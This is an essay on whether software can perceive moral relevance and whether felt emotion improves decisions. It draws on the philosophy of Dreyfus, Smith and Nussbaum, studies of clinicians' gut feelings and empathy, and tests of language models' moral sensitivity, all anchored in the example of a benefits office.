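Philosophers saw behind it the larger problem of how a thinker finds the few facts relevant to what it is doing without checking everything it knows. Daniel Dennett illustrated this in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that carries the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, and the bomb goes off while it is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They build a third that can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it sits outside the room, listing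 the thousands of consequences it has decided to ignore.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and a persistent critic of early AI, thought that people escape this problem because they never start with a set of neutral facts. As an Aeon essay on artificial souls summarises his view, our bodies shape what we can do and our needs tie our projects together, which is how we can tell what matters in a practical situation. A thirsty person doesn't check each item in the kitchen for its relevance to thirst. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus also stressed the customs that people grow up with and know how to follow without having learned them as a list of facts.

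His argument can be put like this:

1. Anyone who acts sensibly in an open-ended situation must find the relevant facts without checking all the others.
2. Only a creature with a body, needs and a place in a community can do that.
3. Software has none of these things.
4. So software cannot act sensibly in an open-ended situation.

Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day. The Aeon essay describes a robot arm that makes coffee in a laboratory but fails in an ordinary kitchen, where too many things might matter for anyone to list them all. But in his second premise, Dreyfus goes from describing how people notice what matters to claiming that nothing else could. Language models now pick out the relevant parts of long documents without having bodies or needs.

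They do this partly through a mechanism called attention. As a model processes a letter, it gives each earlier word a weight for its bearing on the current one. The weight that word $i$ gives to word $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers that the model computes from the two words in a way that training has shaped. The better the two lists match, the larger the weight, and the weights add up to one. The model therefore never has to prove that the colour of the notepaper is irrelevant, as Dennett's second robot would. It can simply give those words very little weight. A large weight is not a judgement that something matters morally, but the mechanism shows that relevance doesn't have to be settled by going through the facts one by one.

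A follower of Dreyfus could answer that the model's sense of relevance comes from us. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues this in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026), a tribute to a philosopher friend. She says language models get the world "on a silver platter" because people have already put it into words. When the mother writes to the office, she chooses a few facts from a terrible month, and that hardest part is done before the model gets the letter. This is a good reason to doubt that the model would do as well on the ward as it does with the letter. However, the caseworker usually has only the letter too. She could go to the ward but almost never does.

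Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, give the argument a biological form. They argue that an algorithm needs a well-defined problem, which the world doesn't supply, so an organism has to turn an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one before it can follow any rule. They call this relevance realization, a term most associated with one of the colleagues, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke. In a talk abstract, Jaeger says the process is "not amenable to algorithmic solutions" and comes from the way living things continually manufacture themselves. A bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself or die, so sugar is good for it in a way that nothing is good for a calculator. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that making sense of one's world is part of being alive and sets living things apart from non-living matter.

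They are right that an organism can't find out what is relevant by consulting a rule, since it would then need another rule to pick the relevant one. But something other than a rule can stop the regress. Evolution has shaped the bacterium to respond to sugar without first applying a rule about relevance, and training can similarly shape a network to respond to certain words. If some difference between the two stops the network from ever framing a problem well, the reason has to lie in self-manufacture itself, which is the weakest part of the argument when applied to a benefits office.

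Things are relevant to an organism, in the first place, because they help or threaten it. But the hospital letter doesn't threaten the caseworker, and her own interests would, if anything, draw her attention to the length of the queue. She notices the letter because she has learned to count somebody else's trouble as a reason, which many living things never learn. So being alive isn't enough for noticing what matters in the claimant's case, and the theory doesn't explain why it should be necessary. The theory does have some force earlier in the process, because somebody other than the program had to turn the vague worry that claimants were drifting away into the well-defined task of predicting missed appointments.

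### Nothing matters to a computer

In 1979 the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". Brian Cantwell Smith built a theory around this complaint in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes judgment from reckoning, at which computers excel. A reckoning system manipulates representations without understanding what they are about. Judgment, as Smith uses the word, is fair-minded thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and it requires what he calls deference. Someone who defers knows that when her picture of the world doesn't match the world, the picture has to change.

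Lucy Keer quotes one of Smith's examples in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, a review of his book. A user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A, but a trickster swaps in his own stick just before the copying starts, and the file goes to that one. According to Smith, the computer has no way of distinguishing the user's particular stick from whatever fits the description "the stick in the drive".

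The benefits office has its own version of the problem. The claimant's record reads "no reason given", and the program computes with that. A person exercising judgment would treat the record as a claim about a particular woman, which might be wrong, and would care whether it was. So the argument runs:

1. To judge a case, one must care whether one's picture of it is right.
2. Nothing matters to a computer.
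3. So computers can reckon but cannot judge.

Smith says that no approach to AI, whether past, current or on the horizon as he saw it, had begun to deal with what building judgment would involve. That leaves open whether someone might find an approach that does. Mitchell believes Smith's assessment still holds. She writes that chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires but, "at least" in her view, have no self for which anything is at stake.

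Even if she is right, it doesn't follow that software can't notice what matters. A con man may be very good at noticing which person in a waiting room is lonely, though he doesn't care about her at all. McDowell would say that the con man doesn't see what a kind person sees, because someone who fully appreciates another person's trouble is already moved to help. But this makes being moved part of the meaning of "see". If the office wants a program to put the hospital letter at the top of the caseworker's pile, the program only has to pick out the right letter, whether or not the letter moves it.

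Caring has a practical effect that picking out letters does not, because a person who cares whether her picture is right may look for a fact that nobody told her to look for. A caseworker who is bothered by reading "no reason given" calls to ask for one. Software can also search for missing facts, but it stops when it meets a condition set by its designers or training. This may be too early, though a tired caseworker also stops too early.

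The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk raised a related difficulty in her 2023 review of Smith's book. His ideal of judgment is very demanding, and he admits that people don't always live up to it. Knowing that people have the capacity is therefore not enough to work out when to keep them in a decision. We would also need to know how often they exercise it well, what happens when they don't, and whether those failures are worse than the machine's. Pamuk thinks some decisions that seem to call for judgment may still be better left to software.

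Pamuk also points out that Smith gives no test for telling tasks that need judgment from those that need only reckoning. A task may start to look like reckoning once a machine does it well. And not every moral theory recognises the division. A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one with the best consequences overall, would find it by calculating from data. Pamuk considers a possible test, drawn from another book on AI, by which political decisions need judgment and purely technical ones don't. Deciding whether a family should lose its income over a missed appointment looks political, while matching a claimant to her file looks technical. But she notes that nearly every decision involving AI might turn out to be political, in which case the test would do little to separate the two kinds of task.

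Smith's defender could say that Pamuk has changed the subject, because Smith wanted to say what judgement is, and an ideal isn't refuted by people who fall short of it. This is fair, but it means that his account can't give the capacity argument the support it needs, because an office deciding whether to have a caseworker judge each file is choosing between her actual judgement and the program's actual output.

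### Abilities people once thought only they had

The pattern Pamuk describes, in which tasks come to look like reckoning, has a long history. She recalls that people in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries saw feats of mental arithmetic as signs of genius, and that the philosopher Condorcet took calculation to be the foundation of all intellectual operations. Once machines could calculate, many people came to call calculation mindless. In the 1920s fourteen experts described intelligence in terms such as abstract thinking, solving problems and the capacity to learn, all of which AI now displays to an impressive degree. Chess is a similar case. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, although it could do nothing except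 play chess.

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found in *The AI Effect* (2023) that people who had learned about advances in AI gave more weight to distinctively human attributes when rating what is essential to being human. If people do this to protect their sense of being special, that is a reason to be suspicious of the claim that machines will never notice what matters. People may single out that ability only because machines have not yet matched it.

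But redrawing the line can also be a reasonable response to evidence. Before Deep Blue, it made sense to think that great chess required a general understanding of the world. Deep Blue showed that it didn't, so people had good reason to stop using chess as a measure of understanding. The record is also one-sided, because people remember the supposedly human abilities that machines acquired and have no reason to list the ones they didn't. And it is easy to build a machine that improves at arithmetic or chess, because they have clear right answers or clear winners, whereas nobody records whether a caseworker has noticed the right fact.

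The essay in Aeon argues that people could eventually build machines with wisdom, creativity and autonomy. It describes a long quarrel between those who explain away whatever makes human beings special and those who declare it beyond explanation. Following Kant and Hegel, it locates our uniqueness in our freedom, and it proposes to analyse freedom into parts that we might understand and recreate in machines. Nobody has carried out this research programme, but the three arguments above don't rule it out. Each relies on something that people have and present software may lack, and on the assumption that nothing else could produce the same result.

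### How language models do on unfamiliar cases

Since 2025 researchers have directly tested whether language models can pick out what matters morally in cases they haven't seen before. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with six models. The first used twelve moral stories from published work and asked 590 people, who needed no philosophical training, to compare pairs of answers. Four of the models did better than members of the public at identifying the morally important features, and none did worse.

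Kilov and colleagues suspected that the stories had made the task too easy. Whoever writes such a story usually leaves out what doesn't matter and marks what does with words like "steal". So for the second experiment they took twelve unpublished stories, removed the morally loaded language and buried the important features among irrelevant details. This time three of the six models did worse than the public, and the other three did about the same. The weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored −0.35 on their scale, which means an assessor would prefer its answer to the human one about 41% of the time. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

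This is the best evidence for the capacity argument among these tests, but it is limited. The test used only twelve stories, and the models are now old. The researchers also chose the best of several human answers to each story but took each model's first answer. An office can't send every file to several caseworkers and keep the best reply. One model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, also beat the public, even on the difficult stories, at saying what further information would help, which is the skill the caseworker needs when she reads "no reason given". However, the researchers had told the models to look for gaps.

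Irrelevant material can also change what a model chooses. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short emotional passages, such as a description of a foul smell, before moral choices. In easy cases, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant passages made one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on average over 30% less likely to choose the action that followed the moral rule. Pleasant and neutral passages also made it less likely to do so, so the extra text may have confused the model regardless of the text's emotional tone. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, was mostly steadier. The idea came from experiments in which smells and noise seemed to affect how people behave. Psychologists dispute what those experiments show, but we shouldn't assume that caseworkers are immune to such distractions.

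Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think that earlier tests underestimated the models. Philosophers had written marking schemes for a set of dilemmas, listing what a good answer should consider, and models had earned mediocre marks when they answered the dilemmas freely. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write their own marking schemes and checked how much of the philosophers' schemes these covered. The two tasks gave very different results on a sample of 100 dilemmas.

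| Model | Covered when writing a marking scheme (%) | Score for a free answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models can identify far more of what matters than their free answers reveal. But Mistral 7B, a small and early model, covers more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro does, so the list-writing task can't be measuring much of what separates a strong model from a weak one. The task is also generous, because the models' schemes contained many considerations that the philosophers' didn't, and a long list is more likely to include the right item. Llama 3.2 3B covered 81% of the philosophers' points here, yet Shaw and colleagues easily dissuaded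 a model of that name and size from helping the victim of a hit-and-run. McDowell's perception of saliences is the ability to let a fact decide the case, which is different from including it in a list.

The most recent of these tests comes from some of the researchers who found the weakness in 2025. For *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 cases and asked eight models from early 2026 to list the morally relevant features of each. Then they added noise, such as irrelevant details, emotional stories or an unrelated chat, and asked again. A model that can tell what matters should give much the same list both times. To compare the lists, the researchers used a program that turns each text into 4,096 numbers, which together define a direction. Texts with similar meanings get similar directions, and identical directions score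 1.

The eight models' average scores ran from 0.80 to 0.86. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, so the noise left most of the content in place. A much smaller model, included as a check, did far worse and sometimes scored no better than it would have for unrelated cases. The noise often changed how many features the eight models listed. Kilov and colleagues think this reflects how finely the models divided up the same content, but they accept that their measure may be too coarse to catch a real change.

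They also say that stability isn't enough, because a model that answered every case with "consider everyone's welfare and be fair" would be perfectly stable without noticing anything. The researchers selected cases using a dictionary of moral words and favoured those that scored highest, because they wanted the clearest examples. The 2025 experiment did nearly the opposite by removing the loaded words. So the newer result shows that current models can keep track of an obvious moral feature in a noisy setting, but leaves open whether they would find one that wasn't flagged by a word like "cruel".

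*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a more general doubt that Haas and colleagues raised in *Nature* the same year, in a roadmap for such tests. Good answers don't show that a model has the understanding or concern that would normally lie behind a person's moral judgement. This matters less for the benefits office, since a program that always put the right letter on top would be useful whether or not it had either. But it is hard to be confident that a program will always do so. We trust a sensible person with a new kind of case because we think we know why she got the old ones right, and we mostly don't know why a language model did.

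The tests also leave out most of what happens in an office. The model received every case as a finished text, with an instruction to analyse it or choose an answer. In an office, the hospital letter might arrive as page six of a scanned bundle about a change of address, with the ward's name in the letterhead and no mention of a child. An office could test whether its program would notice that the page matters by running it on a few hundred real bundles, and would learn more by also giving those bundles to its caseworkers.

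## What does emotion add to a decision, and must it be felt?

Suppose the caseworker phones the claimant whose score is 85. The woman says she's fine and will come in when she can, but her voice catches on "fine". The caseworker might now do any of four things, and people who say machines lack emotion could have any of them in mind.

She can classify the emotion by recognising that the woman is frightened rather than annoyed. She can understand it by working out that the woman fears for her child and is ashamed to ask an office for favours. She can respond with feeling, either by catching some of the fear or by feeling concern for the woman. And she can let the emotion guide her decision by calling off the review.

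People and programs can recognise an emotion, understand it, feel sympathy or respond to it without doing all four. Call-centre software can label a voice "distressed" without any idea why. A debt collector may understand what a debtor fears and use it against her. Many officials feel sorry for someone and send the letter anyway. If an office has a rule excusing parents whose children are in hospital, the parents' distress affects its decisions even when nobody on the staff feels anything.

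Software can already do some classifying, some understanding and some acting on the result. Feeling is the only ability here that it might lack entirely. So the capacity argument has to show that feeling improves a decision in some way that the other three abilities alone can't.

### Emotion as a way of seeing value

Some philosophers think we find out what is valuable partly by having emotions. Martha Nussbaum argues in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) that an emotion is a judgement about something that matters to one's own life and that one doesn't fully control. Her grief at her mother's death, for example, was her recognition that someone immensely important to her was gone. On her account, compassion contains three judgements: that someone's trouble is serious, that they didn't bring it on themselves, and that their good matters to the person feeling compassion.

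The caseworker can check the first two of these judgements by phoning the ward, and a language model could infer them from the hospital's letter. Nussbaum doesn't think an emotion needs any particular bodily sensation, so the model's lack of bodily sensations wouldn't count against it. But if Haugeland was right that computers don't give a damn, the model can't make the third judgement, because it has no concerns that could include the claimant's good.

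Christine Tappolet thinks emotions are more like perceptions than judgements. In *Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2016), she points to people who are terrified on a plane although they believe flying is safe. If their fear were a judgement that flying is dangerous, they would be contradicting themselves. Their fear is more like an optical illusion in which two lines still look unequal after we have measured them. On this view, fear is how danger appears to us, and we can usually trust it unless we have a reason not to. Tappolet's version does require feeling, because the feeling is the perception.

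Michael Brady raises a good objection in *Emotional Insight* (2013). If somebody asks why you think a wall is white, you can answer "I can see it." But "I'm afraid of it" isn't a good answer to why you think a dog is dangerous, because you would be expected to mention something about the dog, such as its teeth. Brady concludes that the main use of an emotion is to hold our attention on something until we understand it. That would make the caseworker's unease a good reason to phone the ward but a poor reason, by itself, to call off the review.

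In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), Ronald de Sousa proposes that emotions act even earlier in a decision, by solving the problem of relevance that defeated Dennett's robots. Fear, for example, narrows what a person thinks about before she starts to reason. De Sousa says we learn which emotion suits which situation from typical scenes that we meet first in childhood and later in stories.

Even if people discover what matters through their feelings, it doesn't follow that somebody has to feel something about each file. A man who can't see red can sort ripe tomatoes from green ones with an instrument that measures the light they reflect. Somebody with normal sight had to decide which readings count as ripe, and should check again when the farm plants a new variety. Similarly, people with feelings may have to set the standards and review them when circumstances change, even if a program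 applies those standards to each file.

Sabine Roeser applies the idea to decisions about risk. Engineers and economists often measure a risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018), she argues that this leaves out much of what makes a risk acceptable, such as whether the people exposed to it agreed and whether they also get the benefits. She thinks we notice these things through sympathy and indignation.

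The benefits office could do the engineers' sum for missed appointments. If an empty appointment costs the office £40 and the score of 85 means an 85% chance of absence, the expected loss is 0.85 × £40 = £34. The sum is the same for a claimant at her child's bedside and one at the races. A manager who feels indignant at treating them alike has noticed that the sum leaves out the reason for the absence.

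Critics usually reply that emotions make people bad at judging risk. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people who are frightened enough stop paying attention to probability. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the next year as a result. Roeser's best answer is that emotions help us judge whether a risk is fair or worth taking, but that we should still use statistics to judge how likely it is. This is reasonable, although the same fear usually affects both judgements, and people find it hard to keep one and discard the other.

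### The Iowa gambling task

The best-known scientific case for emotion in decisions comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he describes patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain above the eyes. They often did well on intelligence tests but managed their lives badly. Damasio once offered such a patient two dates for his next appointment. The man spent nearly half an hour considering his other engagements, the likely weather and anything else that might affect either date. When Damasio told him to come on the second date, he agreed.

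Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When something goes badly for us, the brain links the situation with the state our body was in. When we later consider a similar option, that bodily state, or a trace of it in the brain, comes back and marks the option as bad before we have reasoned about it. We can then drop that option and think about the rest, whereas without these markers we would have to think about every option.

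His colleague Antoine Bechara led the design of a card game to test this, now called the Iowa gambling task. A player who starts out knowing nothing about the payoffs draws a hundred cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card from decks A and B wins $100 of play money, and every card from C and D wins $50. Some cards also carry a fine. Over ten cards, the fines come to $1,250 in A or B but only $250 in C or D. The player therefore loses $250 for every ten cards drawn from A or B, despite the larger wins, and gains $250 for every ten from C or D.

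In 1997 Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues measured how much players sweated during the game and regularly stopped them to ask what they thought was going on. Healthy players began to sweat more when about to pick from a bad deck, and began to avoid those decks, before they could say what was wrong with them. The patients never developed this sweating response. Some worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

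Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the result in 2004. The original experiment asked players broad questions, such as what they knew about the game. Maia and McClelland used the same game but asked much more specific questions, including how good or bad each deck was and what players expected to win or lose from it. Players who were choosing well could nearly always say enough to explain why. If people already know which decks are bad, that knowledge may both guide their choices and make them sweat.

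This leaves the patients who knew which decks were bad and still chose them, whom Bechara and Damasio stressed in their reply. But at least some of the patients' losses may have come from trouble changing their minds. The bad decks pay well until the big fines start, so a player has to abandon a good first impression. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the fines came early, and patients with this kind of damage then did about as well as healthy people. The evidence that this part of the brain matters for decisions is strong, but the evidence that these patients lack a bodily feeling is much weaker.

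It is also easy to write a program that plays this game well and feels nothing. The program keeps an estimate $V_d$ of what a card from deck $d$ is worth, and adjusts it after each draw:

$$V_d \leftarrow V_d + \alpha\,(r - V_d)$$

Here $r$ is what the latest card from that deck won or lost, and $\alpha$ is a small number that sets how far one card can move the estimate. As long as the program keeps trying all four decks, its estimates will eventually hover around −$25 for a card from A or B and +$25 for a card from C or D. A negative estimate does what Damasio's marker is supposed to do, since it counts against a bad option without any reasoning about why the option is bad. So other systems may be able to choose well without feelings, even if people cannot.

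However, the program has the advantage that every card comes with a score, unlike a hospital letter. The caseworker knows from the rest of her life that a sick child matters, and she applies that knowledge to a file she has never seen before. Somebody has to supply the program with a substitute for that knowledge.

### Doctors' gut feelings about sick children

If feelings carry information, people who act on them should sometimes be right where they would otherwise be wrong. Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, which followed 3,890 children who came to family doctors and community paediatricians in Flanders with an acute illness. After examining each child, the doctors recorded their overall clinical impression and, separately, whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they weren't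 sure why.

Of the 3,369 children whose illness the doctors judged not to be serious, six later went into hospital with a serious infection.

| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor had a gut feeling | 2 | 44 |
| Doctor had none | 4 | 3,319 |

The usual way to measure the worth of such a sign is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the sign appears in children who have the illness with how often it appears in children who don't:

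$$\frac{2/6}{44/3363} \approx 25.5$$

This is a very high ratio, since a sign that carried no information would score 1. But serious infections are so rare in this group that the child was probably all right even when the doctor had a gut feeling that something was wrong. The feeling raised the chance of a serious infection from about 0.2% to about 4%. If the doctors had acted on it every time, they might have caught two of the six missed cases, but they would also have had 44 false alarms. That is worthwhile if acting means getting a second opinion, and Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend little more than that, a careful examination, and advice to the parents about what to watch for.

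With only six missed cases, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 82. The feelings were also less mysterious than they may have seemed to the doctors. They were more likely when a child was drowsy or didn't laugh, and much more likely when a parent said that this illness was different from earlier ones. To some extent the doctors were picking up the worry of a parent, who knew the child better. More experienced doctors' feelings were no more accurate, and they had them less often, perhaps because they had learned to treat the same signs as part of the examination.

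A larger English study, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018), was less encouraging. It covered 8,377 children with coughs and chest infections. Clinicians had a gut feeling about 20% of them and prescribed antibiotics to 82% of those children, compared with 26% of the others. Within 30 days, 1.8% of the children who aroused a gut feeling were admitted to hospital, compared with 0.7% of the rest. But after adjustment for signs the clinicians had already recorded, such as wheezing, the feeling no longer predicted admission, so it seems to have strongly affected what clinicians did without adding to the information they had written down.

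The two studies asked about somewhat different things. The Belgian doctors reported a feeling that went beyond the evidence, while many of the English doctors seem to have meant only that the child was ill. Even so, when Turnbull and colleagues looked only at feelings about children who didn't seem very ill, they found no clear link with admission. Few of these children were admitted, so the study could have missed a link.

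Findings from hospital emergency departments are also mixed. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (2019) reports that alarm alone didn't significantly predict serious bacterial infection, but that a clinician's sense of reassurance helped to rule it out. Urbane, Petrosina and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Clinical Signs at Presentation and Clinician's Non-analytical Reasoning in Prediction Models*, then used both feelings as inputs to a statistical model. They measured how often a model assigned a higher risk to a randomly chosen child with a serious infection than to one without. In new hospitals, a model using six clinical signs did this 69% of the time, and one using four signs and the two feelings did it 75% of the time.

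A tool can use a feeling as one more piece of data. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule for family doctors that treats the doctor's gut feeling as one of four warning signs, alongside breathlessness, a high temperature and, in very young children, diarrhoea. If none of the four is present, a serious infection is very unlikely. The capacity argument tends to leave out this role, in which a person contributes her reaction and the rule combines it with the other signs.

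It's less clear what this means for the benefits office. The doctors saw a child who wasn't laughing and a worried parent, while the caseworker usually works from a file. She might get a similar feeling from hearing someone's voice catch on the phone, but nobody has measured how often caseworkers have such feelings or how often the feelings are right.

### Felt empathy in the clinic

The psychiatrist Jodi Halpern thinks feelings do more than warn us that something is wrong. Doctors traditionally aimed for detached concern, which meant understanding a patient's feelings without being moved by them. In *From Detached Concern to Empathy* (2001), Halpern argues that a doctor who is moved notices different things, such as when to pause and what to ask next, and that patients tell the doctor more when they see this emotion. By this argument, a caseworker who feels something when the claimant's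 voice catches will wait a moment longer before speaking, and the claimant may then mention the hospital.

Halpern knows that feeling can also mislead a doctor. One of her patients refused dialysis after an amputation and the collapse of her marriage. The doctors were so affected by her hopelessness that they took it as an accurate view of her future, and let her die. Halpern thinks they shared the woman's despair without being curious about it, and so never found out whether it might lift. So for Halpern, empathy includes being curious about the other person's feelings as well as sharing them.

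Halpern extended the argument to machines in *In Principle Obstacles for Empathic AI* (2022), written with Carlos Montemayor and Abrol Fairweather. They accept that an AI system might work out what a patient feels. But it has no feelings of its own to resonate with hers and no concern for what happens to her, and they think better engineering won't change this. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (2024) also accepts that AI may match people at recognising emotions, but says that current AI neither shares emotions nor cares about anyone's welfare.

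One response is that this sets the bar too high. According to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026), health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. By this definition, an AI system could qualify without feeling anything. But the office needs to know whether someone who understands without being moved will miss things, and it can't learn that from a dispute over the word "empathy". Halpern's claim about attention concerns what people do, so researchers could test it by comparing the questions that doctors and programs ask and what patients tell them in return.

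In the 2025 tests by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, one model was good at identifying what further information would help, though the tests didn't require it to detect a catch in anyone's voice. So Halpern may be right about how people come to ask good questions, but Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather haven't shown that a system needs feelings to learn to ask them.

Even strong opponents of machine empathy accept some uses of software. *Why care resists coding* (2026) argues that care is an embodied, emotional relationship between people who are both vulnerable. It mainly objects to AI that takes over work with patients, and it accepts software that supports a clinician who still interprets the case and is responsible for the result. By that standard, a program that puts the hospital letter on top of the caseworker's pile would probably be acceptable.

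### What the tests of machine empathy measure

Several experiments seem to show that machines are already better than people at empathy, and others seem to show that people don't want empathy from machines. The results are compatible because the experiments measure different things.

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five multiple-choice tests of emotional understanding that psychologists had designed for people. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor has left Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In others, the test-taker chooses the best thing to do for a colleague who has started to cry. The models averaged 81%, while the people in the original studies averaged 56%.

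Those models date from around the end of 2024, and newer ones probably do at least as well. But each question describes a situation in a few sentences and offers a short list of answers, one of them already marked as best on the basis of expert judgement or psychological theory. The caseworker heard the claimant say on the phone that she was fine, and had no list of answers to choose from. Schlegel and colleagues accept that real conversations are more ambiguous than their tests, and that the results don't show whether AI can share anyone's feelings. They add that people often do worse in real life than they could on a test, because they are tired or would rather not know what someone else feels.

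Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, tested how compassionate written replies seem. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by GPT-4 and one by a person. In one experiment, the human replies came from volunteers on a Canadian crisis line. GPT-4's replies averaged 4.08 out of 5 for compassion, and the volunteers' averaged 3.47. When labels showed who had written each reply, GPT-4's lead shrank by more than half but didn't disappear.

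Ovsyannikova and colleagues point out that the people who gave these ratings weren't the people in trouble. The comparison is also a little unfair to the volunteers, who were trained to talk on the phone but had to write in the experiment. Other research has had similar results, though. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review from July 2026, covers eight studies of empathy in replies to patients. In most of them, raters found the models' replies at least as empathetic as the doctors', and one study found no significant difference.

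Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested whether people respond differently to a message when they believe a human wrote it. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Participants rated the replies as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them, according to Hebrew University's summary (2025). Nautilus, a science magazine, describes an experiment in which 1,000 people shared a recent emotional experience. Those who believed a person had replied had more positive feelings and fewer negative ones afterwards. In another experiment, 40% of participants were willing to wait up to two years for a human reply.

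In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), participants could choose whether to receive empathy from a human or an AI, as people usually can outside a laboratory. They tended to choose a human, even though they rated the AI's empathy higher. People seem to want something from another person besides well-chosen words, perhaps the knowledge that someone has spent time on them and cares.

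Preferring a response labelled as human doesn't show that a person understands the recipient better, and the preference may change if attitudes to AI change. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (2024) objects to judging the value of empathy by the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child believes in it, and some people would benefit from therapy but avoid it because they distrust psychologists.

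The models in these experiments made no decisions about the people they replied to, which is the main reason the results can't settle the matter for the benefits office. A language model could write the claimant a letter full of understanding for her situation, telling her that her payments have stopped. A blunt caseworker could be curt with her on the phone and cancel the review. The claimant would certainly prefer the phone call, even though the letter would probably be rated more compassionate.

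The psychologist M. J. Crockett thinks even a good letter couldn't contain compassion. In *What AI Can't Know*, Crockett discusses attempts to build AI systems on Buddhist ethics, which appeal because a machine has no bodily temptations and could offer guidance to anyone at any hour. But Crockett argues that ethical wisdom is embodied and relational, and that people cultivate it "warm hand to warm hand". A virtual version of Crockett's own teacher, Roshi Joan Halifax, may well exist one day, Crockett writes, "but you can't lie in the grass with a chatbot", as Crockett and Halifax did shortly before Halifax had heart surgery.

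This is convincing about what a teacher gives a student. Crockett valued that afternoon partly because Halifax was mortal and was there, and no advice could replace that. But a benefits claimant's relationship with a caseworker consists of a few letters and perhaps one phone call. Crockett's argument gives a reason to want compassionate caseworkers if they have time to get to know claimants, but to expect little from them if they have four minutes per file. It also suggests that caseworkers learn compassion from people who have it, which could become harder in an office that automates most of its contact with claimants.

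### Empathy has favourites

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks we should welcome less empathy in our decisions. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he defines empathy as feeling what you think another person feels, and compares it to a spotlight that lights up one person and leaves everybody else in the dark. We point it most readily at people who are near us, attractive or like ourselves.

One of his examples is an experiment that Daniel Batson and colleagues published in 1995. They told students about Sheri Summers, an invented ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for treatment that would make her more comfortable. The students could move her up the list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer. About a third of the students asked to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those asked to imagine her feelings.

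Bloom also objects that empathy doesn't respond to the number of people in need. In 2005 Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked people to donate towards treatment for sick children. A single child with a name and a photograph attracted larger donations than a group of eight. Nobody believes that one child matters more than eight, but people can only imagine being one frightened child at a time.

A benefits office sees many cases like Sheri's. One claimant describes her nights on the ward in a moving letter. Another, whose mother is dying, writes only "family reasons", because he is private or his English is poor. A caseworker who relies on her feelings will excuse the first and review the second. A program might avoid this, since it need not give a long, touching letter more weight than two words. But if engineers have trained the program on caseworkers' past decisions, it will have learned to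 favour good letter-writers too.

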